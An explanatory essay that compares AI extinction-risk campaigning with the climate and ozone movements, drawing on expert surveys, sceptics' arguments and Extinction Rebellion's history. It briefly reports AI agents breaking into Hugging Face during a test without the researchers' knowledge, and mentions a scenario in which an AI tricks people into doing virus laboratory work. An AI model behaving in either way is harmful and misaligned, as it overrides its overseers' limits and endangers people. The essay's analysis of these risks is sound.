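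The researchers defined "catastrophic" as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so an event could meet this definition without coming close to causing human extinction. The percentages are averages of the panel's personal judgements, and the researchers warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line. The experts also disagreed about which risks matter most, and no risk appeared on more than 27% of their top-three lists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

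### Who counts as an expert?

With AI, the answer depends largely on which group is asked, and each group has a weakness. In climate science, the obvious group to ask was people who published on the climate, and agreement rose with expertise.

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, but most do not study what might go wrong with much more powerful ones. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. Those who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. Field interprets this as a gap in knowledge, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so their concern may explain their knowledge. The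 pattern is weaker in the AI Impacts data, where researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or only somewhat higher probabilities than the rest.

Safety researchers have studied the arguments most closely, but many of them chose the field because they found those arguments convincing. People who attend a talk about existential risk are self-selected in a similar way. When the audience at a public Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the mean among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)).

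Staff at the leading AI companies see new systems first, but they also have money and reputations at stake, which could bias them in either direction. The AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents them, because their employers now publish less. In Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 of the 25 leading researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. One of the interviewers, David Krueger, runs a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI.

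Another option is to ask "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament in which they debated long-term risks with specialists. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%, which Saeri and colleagues cite as the tournament's result. The superforecasters' median was below 0.4%, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. However, a good record on elections or wars may be little evidence of skill at forecasting AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI did reach it, so both estimates were far too low. The institute's current panel mixes AI scientists with industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and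 forecasters (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

Social scientists also have relevant expertise, because whether a dangerous AI system could kill everyone depends partly on how governments, companies and armies respond to it. No single discipline covers the whole question, whereas climate scientists could settle the cause of global warming largely by themselves.

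### Collective statements and official assessments

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement gives no probability, date or policy, so someone who thought the risk was 1% or who opposed a pause in AI development could still sign it. It shows that many prominent experts take extinction seriously, but it cannot show what share of the field does, because people chose whether to sign.

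The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing in AI to an IPCC assessment. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries nominate advisers. It covers dangers ranging from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control. The 2026 edition says that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, and that AI systems at the time could not yet cause one. It does not estimate the probability of extinction or recommend policies.

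In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The panel must summarise existing research every year in a form that is useful to governments but does not tell them what to do.

Like the IPCC, both bodies review research done by others. The main difference is that government delegates approve the IPCC's summary line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for governments to claim later that they disagree with it. The International AI Safety Report doesn't need their approval, because its writers have the final say over the text. It can come out every year and keep up better with a fast-moving field, but a government that dislikes a conclusion can ignore it.

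### The case against worrying about extinction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can give a meaningful probability of extinction from AI. There are no past cases to count, as insurers have for house fires, and no accepted theory to calculate from, as astronomers have for asteroids, so estimates rest on personal judgement. Nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events this rare, either. They conclude that governments should not base policy on such numbers. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they add that powerful inventions take decades to spread through an economy, which gives people time to adapt and keep control.

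Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that predictions of extinction are too vague to test. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. In the same article, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, responds to the idea that an AI system might design a virus to kill everyone. He compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model. If it were easy, he says, designing drugs would be easy too.

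Other sceptics doubt that current methods will produce AI powerful enough to be that dangerous. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and not from the physical world. He also sees no reason why an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that language models remain unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data. Many researchers share at least part of this view. In the Cybernews survey, more than half thought that artificial general intelligence would need a new breakthrough, and 69.6% thought that superintelligence would.

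Those who worry about extinction reply that a risk nobody can estimate can't be called negligible. Hinton, for example, says people should be cautious because they don't know what will happen. On viruses, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that a much smarter system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, since scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Hinton adds that there would be "countless other ways". That makes Xing's objection less decisive, but Khlaaf says nobody can test this kind of claim.

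Recent events have weakened some of the sceptics' arguments more than others. AI systems now help solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they only repeat what they have read. The Hugging Face attack, which happened without the knowledge of the researchers running the test, supports the warning that AI systems may use harmful means to reach a goal. It also gives campaigners a partial answer to Khlaaf, because researchers can test for such behaviour. But the attack does not show that AI systems seek power for themselves or could kill everyone, nor does it solve the problem, raised by Narayanan and Kapoor, of how to calculate a probability.

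Few of these sceptics think AI is safe. In 2023 Marcus signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. In November 2026 Kapoor warned that AI could give hackers a temporary advantage over defenders, and Khlaaf warned that using it to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures (Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*). They disagree with the AI risk movement mainly about which dangers deserve attention first.

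### How much agreement there is on each claim

The percentages below come from the 2024 AI Impacts survey unless the table names another source.

| Level of agreement | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Widely agreed | AI's role in spreading false information is a serious concern | 83% call it a substantial or extreme concern |
| Widely agreed | AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% in Field's survey |
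| Widely agreed | AI safety needs more research | 72% |
| Majority view | The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is at least 10% | 51%, a bare majority |
| Openly disputed | Powerful AI with the wrong goals is a serious concern | 46% call it a substantial or extreme concern |
| Openly disputed | AI development should go more slowly | 34% prefer a slower pace, 29% the current one and 34% a faster one |
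| Openly disputed | Current methods can lead to superintelligence | 69.6% in the Cybernews survey say it needs a breakthrough |
| Openly disputed | Literal extinction is likely enough to guide policy | Medians of about 3% for specialists and below 0.4% for superforecasters in the 2022 tournament; some sceptics reject any figure |

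## Is it too early to mobilise over AI risk?

Eevee (2024) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can, *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* Matrice Jacobine answered that PauseAI imitates the climate movement without understanding how social movements work. Jacobine argued that AI protesters lack the scientific consensus that climate protesters have, so blockading an AI company's office to warn of extinction was like "staging an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th-century".

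Greg_Colbourn, who supports a pause, replied that experts already agree enough that the risk is real and significant. He compared the scientific consensus on AI risk to that on climate change in the late 1980s, but the closeness of a global catastrophe to that of climate change in the 2040s. Harlan pointed out that a comparison with the time before the climate consensus need not go back to the 19th century, since "1990 or so" would do. Colbourn agreed, and likened James Hansen's 1988 Senate testimony to the 2023 Senate hearings on AI. Six months later, Holly Elmore asked how people think such consensuses come about. She thought they come about partly because people act as if the issue matters and resist industry's attempts to obscure it.

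### Which climate year does AI resemble?

Scientific agreement on the cause of warming, the creation of the IPCC and mass climate protests came in different decades. AI can therefore resemble climate change in one year on one measure and in a very different year on another. The table's percentages for AI researchers come from the 2024 AI Impacts survey.

| Measure | Climate | AI in late 2026 | Nearest climate date |
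|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on mechanism | In 1979 Charney's panel agreed that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and roughly by how much | 46% call powerful AI with the wrong goals a substantial or extreme concern | 1938 to 1965 |
| Agreement on severity | From 1979 to 2013 scientists mostly worked with one range, 1.5 to 4.5°C for doubled carbon dioxide | 51% put extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more | Before 1979 |
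| Observed harm | Hansen said in 1988 that warming had begun; the IPCC cautiously agreed in 1995 | AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026; nothing close to a catastrophe has happened | About 1988 |
| International assessment body | The IPCC began in 1988 and first reported in 1990 | Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit; the UN created a panel in 2025 | 1988 to 1990 |
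| Public awareness | Front-page news in 1988; a march of hundreds of thousands in 2014 | Warnings make the news in many countries; marches draw hundreds | Between 1988 and 2014 |
| Time thought to remain | Decades, with no agreed date for a catastrophe | From a few years to never | None yet; the 2040s, according to Colbourn |

The dates in the last column are judgements, and the one for mechanism is the easiest to dispute. In 1938 most meteorologists doubted Callendar's theory, and in 1965 President Johnson's advisers accepted it but could not say how much warming to expect. AI researchers take the warnings about their field more seriously than meteorologists took Callendar's theory, but they still disagree about whether a very capable system would seek power.

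Climate scientists still do not fully agree on how severe climate change will be. The sociologist Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, notes that it could be anything from a minimal to a catastrophic problem, depending on how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, cite a survey in which 88% of IPCC authors called climate change a crisis, which is a much weaker claim than calling it an extinction risk. AI researchers are further from agreement on the severity of AI risk, because they have no shared range of possible outcomes.

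The assessment of AI risk is close to the stage that climate assessment had reached when the IPCC began. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, later told the US Senate that climate assessments before then came from a small group of "largely self-selected scientists" (Benedick 2005, in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). In the summer of 1987 he recommended a formal international body, because he thought a larger and more diverse group working under governments would be more credible. Some officials who usually opposed environmental rules backed him because they expected governments to gain more control over the science. The International AI Safety Report falls between these two arrangements, since governments nominate advisers but do not approve the text.

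Public awareness is hard to date because people can support a campaign's demand without sharing its reasons. When a commenter in Eevee's thread said that the public already favours slowing AI down, another replied that this is different from wanting to slow it down because of existential risk.

The dispute depends most on how much time people think is left. Colbourn's "2040s" means that he thinks an AI catastrophe is as near today as a climate catastrophe will be in the 2040s. If Jacob Coxon is right that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of this decade, campaigners cannot wait for agreement like the IPCC's of 2001, which came 13 years after Hansen's testimony. If AI researchers' median date of 2042 for machines that outperform people at every task is closer to correct, they might just have time. Jacobine cited expert forecasts for AGI that ranged from the middle of this century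 into the next, which would leave much more time.

The mid-19th century is too early a comparison on every measure. Arrhenius did not calculate the effect of doubled carbon dioxide until 1896, and no government was assessing it. Harlan and Colbourn are about right on institutions and publicity, but their dates overstate how settled the science of AI risk is. By the late 1980s climate scientists had an agreed estimate of carbon dioxide's effect and were arguing about whether the warming was visible yet, whereas AI researchers are still arguing about whether the danger exists.

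### Thirty years from Hansen to mass protest

Scientific agreement alone did not bring climate protesters onto the streets. Extinction Rebellion and Thunberg's school strike began in 2018, 30 years after Hansen's testimony and 17 years after the IPCC concluded that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the recent warming. The wave of mass protest peaked in 2019. If an AI movement followed the same schedule from the Senate hearings of 2023, it would peak in the 2050s, about a decade after the researchers' median date of 2042.

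This is a good reason not to treat the climate timetable as a model, but it doesn't show that earlier protest would have worked. Grundmann blames slow climate policy mainly on the place of fossil fuels in the economy. Energy, housing, farming and transport all produce greenhouse gases, so many people and companies had reasons to resist, and no quick substitute existed. A mass movement in 1990 would have met the same obstacles.

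The climate record also gives little support to Elmore's suggestion that campaigning helps to create consensus. Scientists agreed on the cause of warming through measurements, models and assessments before a mass movement existed. Campaigners can still affect how much research governments pay for and whether anyone hears the results. That role is smaller than the one Elmore suggests, but it may matter more for AI than for climate, because companies hold much of the evidence about AI.

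### What governments knew when they protected the ozone layer

Governments have sometimes acted on a global danger before scientists could prove it. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer and damage crops. In September 1987, states agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, because CFCs might be destroying this ozone.

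Scientists had suspected the danger to ozone for 13 years by then. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying the effects of NASA rockets, worked out that chlorine in the upper atmosphere could set off a chain reaction that would destroy ozone for decades, but they thought there was very little chlorine there. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as a source. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards until radiation splits them and releases their chlorine. Benedick recalls that the finding met a "firestorm of criticism" from scientists and businesses.

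Many Americans stopped buying aerosol deodorant and hair spray anyway. According to Scientific American's *How the Montreal Protocol Helped Save Earth from a Climate Time Bomb*, American personal care products accounted for 75% of the world's CFC use in 1974, so the fall in demand pushed companies to find alternatives. The United States partly banned CFCs in spray cans in 1977.

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish the result because it seemed so hard to believe. Satellites had also measured the low ozone, but their software rejected the readings because they were so far below what models predicted.

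When negotiators met in Montreal, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. The models' predictions varied and sometimes contradicted each other, and they showed no global loss for at least another 20 years at existing emissions. The available measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Benedick describes the Montreal Protocol as preventive action against "speculative future dangers".

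Some opponents of the treaty used the scientific uncertainty to argue against it. In early 1987, some officials in Washington began to "reopen basic questions about the scientific evidence", according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). European governments also resisted the treaty, often relying on data from their own chemical companies. American negotiators once found an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem.

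The evidence arrived within months of the signing.

| Question | September 1987 | May 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Was chlorine causing the Antarctic hole? | Several competing theories | Yes; scientists who had favoured natural causes accepted the evidence |
| Had ozone declined over populated northern regions? | No statistically meaningful loss | Down 1.7 to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986, and 2.3 to 6.2% in winter |
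| Would the treaty protect the ozone layer? | Negotiators agreed to halve CFC use by 1998 | Probably not; repairing the Antarctic hole would need an almost total ban |

Two research aircraft took the decisive measurements over Antarctica in August and September 1987, as diplomats were finishing the treaty. Zurer (1988), in *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic*, reports that the flights measured up to 500 times the normal amount of chlorine monoxide, a by-product of the reaction that destroys ozone. Ozone disappeared in exactly the same places. In hindsight, an expedition in 1986 had already collected the key data, but many sceptics were not convinced until the flights.

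In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of more than 100 scientists, published its reanalysis of nearly all the existing measurements. It judged that chlorine from human activity was mainly responsible for the losses over Antarctica, but concluded only that CFCs and other gases "may" explain all or part of the decline in the north. Benedick's claim that the findings implicated CFCs beyond dispute is therefore fair only for Antarctica, and Grundmann is right that the panel agreed on the loss of ozone without agreeing on its cause everywhere. A Canadian government scientist also attacked how the panel had corrected older ground measurements.

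By September 1988 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to end CFC use completely (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation*, 1988). The Montreal Protocol made this easier because it required a new scientific assessment at least every four years. States could start with a freeze and a partial cut, then tighten the limits as they learned more.

Benedick and Grundmann draw opposite lessons about scientific consensus. Benedick calls it "essential", pointing to a report on the ozone layer that about 150 scientists from several countries prepared before the talks. Grundmann, in *Ozone and climate*, argues that ambitious policy does not require a consensus. In his later article he gives more weight to the small number of producers, five companies in four countries, and to the cheap substitutes that were becoming available. American companies already faced the spray-can ban and wanted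 similar rules for their European competitors.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Benedick means agreement about the state of the evidence. Negotiators shared an account of what scientists did and did not know, but had no proof that CFCs had done any damage. The International AI Safety Report could serve a similar purpose for AI. It would be harder to find a counterpart to the chlorine theory, which scientists could test in a laboratory and by flying into the ozone hole. A halt to training also has no obvious equivalent of the cheap substitute for CFCs, and it is harder to introduce in part than a cut in CFCs. The Czech proposal to license large training runs is closer to the ozone approach.

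The ozone treaty did not depend on strong public concern either. In an American poll taken a few months after the signing, ozone ranked 14th among 28 environmental problems, according to Dialogue Earth. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke notes that few newspaper stories appeared between 1977 and 1985, when governments developed much of the policy, and concludes that hype was unnecessary. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who worked on the Antarctic hole, gives the American public more credit because shoppers had abandoned aerosols in the 1970s, but even on her account they did so without a mass protest movement. Campaigners can use the ozone case to justify acting before there is proof, but not to show that marches are the way to bring about such action.

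### Does hearing about a consensus change people's minds?

A consensus might still help a movement by persuading the public. The website Skeptical Science argues that people demanded controls on tobacco once they realised that scientists agreed it was harmful. It adds that opponents of regulation have long understood this. In 2002, for example, the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised politicians to cast doubt on the scientific consensus about global warming.

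van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the idea on 1,104 Americans. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and answered questions about their own views. Most then saw one of 11 versions of a message about the consensus, such as a sentence or a pie chart, while a control group did not. At the end everyone answered the questions again.

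| Answer, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated agreement among scientists | 67.0 | 79.7 | +12.7 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 73.1 | 77.0 | +3.9 |
| Belief that humans are causing it | 64.0 | 68.0 | +4.0 |
| Worry about it | 62.8 | 67.3 | +4.5 |
| Support for public action | 75.2 | 76.9 | +1.7 |

The researchers call perceived consensus a "gateway belief". In their model, learning that scientists agree makes people more likely to accept climate change and worry about it, which in turn raises support for action. The last step is weak. Messages about the consensus raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points compared with the control group, but multiplying the model's coefficients along each path from there to support for action gives a gain of only about half a point out of 100. Republicans responded more than Democrats,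 possibly because Democrats started closer to the top of the scale.

Većkalov and colleagues ran a larger test with 10,527 people in 27 countries. They measured effects in standard deviations, which reflect how widely answers vary; 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree moved their estimates of the consensus by 0.47. It moved their own beliefs by only 0.06 to 0.10 and their worry by 0.05, which was not clearly different from zero. It had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that 88% of IPCC authors see a crisis worked no better. The participants were volunteers recruited online, and 68% had a university degree, so they don't represent the 27 populations. Still, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments also found that such messages had no effect on support for action.

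These experiments measure how one short message affects people who have heard about climate change for years. They can't show what would have happened if scientists had never agreed, or how much a consensus influences judges, journalists and ministers. But they make it doubtful that campaigners need a 97% figure to win public support. Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus*, also doubt that efforts to publicise the figure have succeeded.

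An honest message about AI would be different in any case. Campaigners could say that 72% of AI researchers want more research on safety, which would sound like a consensus but not like a reason to stop. Or they could say that about half of researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, which implies that the other half put it lower. A test of that message would have to check whether it reduces concern among people who had assumed that experts agree. People do lower their estimates of agreement when they hear about dissent. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* reviews several experiments in which sceptical articles and videos had this effect.

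### Is a 1% chance enough?

Many campaigners think the search for a consensus misses the point, because a small chance of killing everyone would justify a halt even if most experts thought it would not happen. In Eevee's thread, Colbourn made the argument with a multiplication. He took a 10% chance that AGI would arrive within five years, then a 10% chance that it would cause extinction if it did:

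0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. Colbourn said that no one would accept such a risk from the pharmaceutical, nuclear or aviation industries, so governments should shut down AGI development at once. He called 1% very conservative. He put the chance of AGI within five years at 50% and the chance of doom if it came at 90%, which together imply a 45% chance of doom.

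The 10% for extinction does not quite fit the calculation. Jacobine offered it as a rough summary of surveys of AI researchers, but those surveys cover AI that arrives much later and outcomes other than extinction, so the figure may be too high. However, the survey answers allow for the possibility that AGI never arrives, so the chance of disaster if it arrives soon could be higher.

Jacobine reached almost the same number by a different method. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave less than a 25% chance of transformative AI by the end of the decade, and less than an 8% chance that it would then run out of control in the way campaigners fear. Multiplying these gives less than 2%, which Jacobine halved to less than 1% because the AI might not come from just making language models larger. Colbourn objected that the 8% didn't include a permanent "AI dystopia". Including it would raise the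 8% to 27%, and the product before halving to almost 7%. But even if a campaigner and a critic both estimate the risk at about 1%, they can still disagree about what to do.

Jacobine mainly replied that governments base industrial regulation on statistical averages, such as how often a type of aircraft crashes, and not on "multiplications of subjective-Bayesian guesses" (personal estimates of probability), so people can accept rules for aircraft without accepting rules based on such guesses. Jacobine compared Colbourn's reasoning to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward. If the reward is large enough, multiplying it by even a minute probability that the stranger will deliver seems to show that you should hand it over. Colbourn answered that 1% is not a minute probability.

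The ozone treaty counts against Jacobine's general claim about regulation, because governments restricted CFCs based on a theory and uncertain models, without a record of past damage from which to calculate an average. But those models rested on chemistry that researchers could check, and the estimates Colbourn multiplies do not. Colbourn's argument works for someone who trusts those estimates to within a factor of ten or so, but someone who thinks the true chance could as easily be one in a million has no reason to accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and doubt that any such number means much.

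The argument also depends on how much a pause would reduce risk and what benefits it would delay. Matthew_Barnett, who expects AI's effects to be overwhelmingly positive, compared delaying AI to delaying a cure for cancer. He would reject a five-year delay that cut existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider supporting one that cut it by 10 points, though he thought a reduction that large was implausible. If the risk over the next five years is 1%, even a pause that removed all of it would cut risk by only 1 point. That falls between his two figures, and he did not say how large a reduction would change his mind.

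Jacobine, although a critic of PauseAI, thought Barnett's argument depended on how much future people count. If the many people who might live in later centuries matter as much as people alive today, preventing extinction is worth almost any delay. Barnett replied that predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach, so nobody should give up large, clear benefits for a tiny and speculative reduction in risk.

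Jacobine also pointed out that climate change, biodiversity collapse and pandemics might each carry a 1% chance of global catastrophe, yet hardly any environmentalists want to halt all industry immediately. Colbourn thought the comparison was wrong. Carbon dioxide becomes disastrous only after decades of emissions, so governments can reduce it gradually, whereas building one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to cause disaster. That is a good answer if a single system could escape control without warning. But if AI grows dangerous in observable stages, governments could tighten limits as they did for CFCs.

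### What a false alarm would cost

Jacobine's last objection was that a movement warning of imminent extinction will look foolish in the 99% of cases where nothing happens. People might then ignore later warnings, so early protest could increase the danger if AGI arrives after the alarm has faded. Colbourn said he would gladly accept the damage to his reputation if everyone survived, and added that campaigners might have prevented the catastrophe. That is possible, but it would be very hard to prove to people who had stopped listening, and the reputations of other people who work on AI safety would also suffer.

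False alarms in environmental history have had very different consequences. Opponents of climate policy still use Newsweek's 1975 article about a cooling world. Some early warnings during the ozone negotiations were also too strong, but they did little lasting harm. One analysis of satellite data had suggested that the world was losing about 1% of its ozone every year. Time's *A Breath of Fresh Air*, reporting on the treaty's signing, gave estimates that as much as 7% had already gone. Six months later, the Ozone Trends Panel found much smaller losses and traced the satellite error to a worn part in the instruments. Governments later strengthened the treaty because the panel had also confirmed that the problem was real.

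AI campaigners do not yet have a body with the evidence to do that for them, so much depends on how they word their warnings. A claim that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe is not proved wrong if none occurs. Coxon likewise warned only of what could happen by the end of the decade, but people are likely to remember the date. If 2031 arrives without a disaster, critics will quote the warning.

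## How did Extinction Rebellion mobilise, and why did it decline?

Extinction Rebellion (XR), the British climate group that AI campaigners have borrowed from most directly, warned of a "dying planet" and asked its supporters to risk prison. Within six months of XR's launch in October 2018, police had arrested more than a thousand supporters in central London. Just over four years after its launch, XR gave up disruption as its main tactic.

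### From Rising Up! to Parliament Square

In 2016 a few experienced activists, including Roger Hallam, Gail Bradbrook and Simon Bramwell, formed the Rising Up! network. Most of its campaigns attracted little support or press attention, as Carvalho and Gardner recount in *Extinction Rebellion*. In December 2017 Hallam wrote a strategy paper called "Pivoting to the Real Issue". Environmental groups generally believed that people would stop paying attention if told how bad climate change could get. Hallam accepted that this might be true of most people, but thought 1 to 5% would be frightened enough to act. He wanted the network to ask those people to break the law and, if necessary, go to prison. Some members thought the plan needed more preparation, but the network went ahead with Extinction Rebellion (XR) as one more Rising Up! campaign.

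The organisers toured the country giving a public talk about the climate crisis that ended with an appeal to join. At first they recruited only a few anarchists, vegan activists and anti-capitalists. Their prospects improved in October 2018, when the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C of warming. George Monbiot mentioned XR in the Guardian, and US senator Bernie Sanders shared the article. A hundred senior academics signed a letter to the newspaper calling for emergency action, according to Rapid Transition Alliance. On 31 October about 1,000 people gathered outside Parliament, heard a "Declaration of Rebellion" against the government and blocked a road. Police arrested fifteen of them.

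XR demanded that the government tell the truth about the crisis, cut net carbon emissions to zero by 2025, and let a citizens' assembly decide how to do it. That deadline was 25 years earlier than the date in the IPCC's timetable. XR relied on scientists for its authority, but both its deadline and its name went well beyond what they had agreed.

### Open to strangers, built for arrest

Anyone could start a local XR group, or chapter, by accepting the three demands and ten principles. The organisers published their logo and artwork for others to copy. Activists had founded 277 chapters by January 2019 and 1,165 in 79 countries by June 2021, about a third of them in the UK. "Affinity groups" of eight to twelve people planned and carried out protests together. Working groups called circles handled jobs such as press and logistics, and approved a proposal if members thought it "safe enough to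 try". Officially, nobody had power over anybody else. Some researchers think this claim hid the power that certain people had, and so made it harder to share.

Earlier environmental activists had mostly taken direct action in small groups of friends who kept their plans secret. Extinction Rebellion (XR) announced its protest dates in advance and invited strangers. Roger Hallam, one of its co-founders, expected that the authorities would have to either let protesters go on blocking the centre of a capital city or arrest thousands of people and run out of officers and cells. He thought either choice would end in negotiation. Supporters also hoped that accepting punishment openly would show the public how serious climate change was.

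Many people came to the London protests to hear speeches rather than to be arrested. XR tried to create a festive atmosphere, with sailing boats parked in the road and performers in red robes.

### The 3.5% rule

XR's founders drew much of their confidence from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. The book compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and finds that nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often. Chenoweth said in a 2013 talk that every nonviolent campaign in the data that mobilised at least 3.5% of the population had succeeded, a finding that became known as the 3.5% rule.

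The percentage refers to attendance at a campaign's largest single event, according to Commons Library, a website for campaigners. A crowd that large can make a country hard to govern and show how many other people sympathise. It can also convince officials and soldiers that the movement will win, so that they change sides.

XR's American website promised that at 3.5% "governments inevitably concede or collapse". The speaker's notes for the recruitment talk gave a range of only 1 to 3%. The UK had about 67 million people in 2019, so the threshold was:

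0.035 × 67,000,000 = 2,345,000 people.

XR's largest turnout was at the Big One, a protest in London in April 2023. Organisers estimated that more than 60,000 people came (Euronews, 2023). That is about 0.09% of the UK population, and XR would have needed 39 times as many to meet the rule. Even this comparison favours XR, because the 60,000 is a total for four days and the rule counts participation in a single event. The lowest figure in the talk, 1%, would have been 670,000 people.

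The more basic objection is that the rule may not apply to a country like Britain. Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, points out that the campaigns in the data were trying to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. None of the nonviolent ones took place in the UK, the United States, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand. An autocrat who uses violence against a huge crowd may lose the army's loyalty, but an elected government has other options, such as granting a few demands, offering the leaders a role or restricting where people can protest.

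Matthews, who supported XR and took part in it, worried that the rule had led the group to concentrate on blocking capital cities and dismiss other methods, such as lobbying or direct action against fossil fuel companies. As a warning, he cites research on American students who built replica shantytowns in the 1980s to make their colleges sell investments linked to apartheid South Africa. The tactic spread quickly because it attracted attention, yet colleges with shantytowns sold these investments more slowly than those without. He shows that XR's founders had no evidence for the guarantee they offered, but not that another strategy would have worked better.

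In a radio interview as early as 2016, Chenoweth said "we don't know yet" when asked whether the findings held for causes such as nuclear disarmament or economic reform. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, describes the 3.5% figure as a rule of thumb drawn from past movements. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached it, and one in Bahrain failed after mobilising more than 6% of the population. The New European (2023) adds the example of Hong Kong, where about two million of some seven million people joined protests that did not win democracy.

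Chenoweth also warned that nobody knows whether the rule holds once campaigners aim for 3.5%. Rupert Read, an XR spokesperson, made a similar point to members in Sheffield in December 2019. He said the successful movements had tried to speak to their whole country and had reached 3.5% as a side effect.

### Who took part

For *A New Climate Movement* (2020), Saunders, Doherty and Hayes interviewed 303 people at XR's London protests of April and October 2019 and received 232 completed questionnaires. They compared the answers with those from two ordinary climate marches a decade earlier.

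| | XR protests, 2019 | Climate marches, 2009 and 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Had never been to a demonstration before | 10.4% | 4.9% |
| Had been to one to five | 40.6% | 29.7% |
| Had been to more than 20 | 18.9% | 25.5% |
| Had a degree or were studying for one | 85.8% | 86.5% |

XR brought in people with little experience of protest, even though it asked more of them than a march does. The researchers also watched the court hearings of 144 people arrested in April. In the 94 cases where the defendant pleaded guilty and the court discussed earlier convictions, only two defendants had one for protest. Defendants were often older than the other protesters. One woman born in 1942 told the court that her generation's "complacency" had led to the climate emergency.

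XR recruited from the same social groups as earlier environmental campaigns. About two-thirds of those surveyed called themselves middle class. Of the people arrested in April who stated their ethnicity, about 95% were white, compared with 86% of the population of England and Wales in the 2011 census. A third of the defendants whose addresses the researchers could trace came from the West Country, particularly places such as Bristol, Stroud and Totnes. Hallam had wanted to attract conservatives too, but the survey found almost none.

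Saunders and colleagues conclude that XR mobilised people who already accepted the climate cause and were frustrated that voting and greener habits had achieved so little. Organising them was impressive, but it is weak evidence that an alarming message can win over people who doubt the danger. AI campaigners who hope to repeat XR's success need to know how many people already share their fear and would act if asked.

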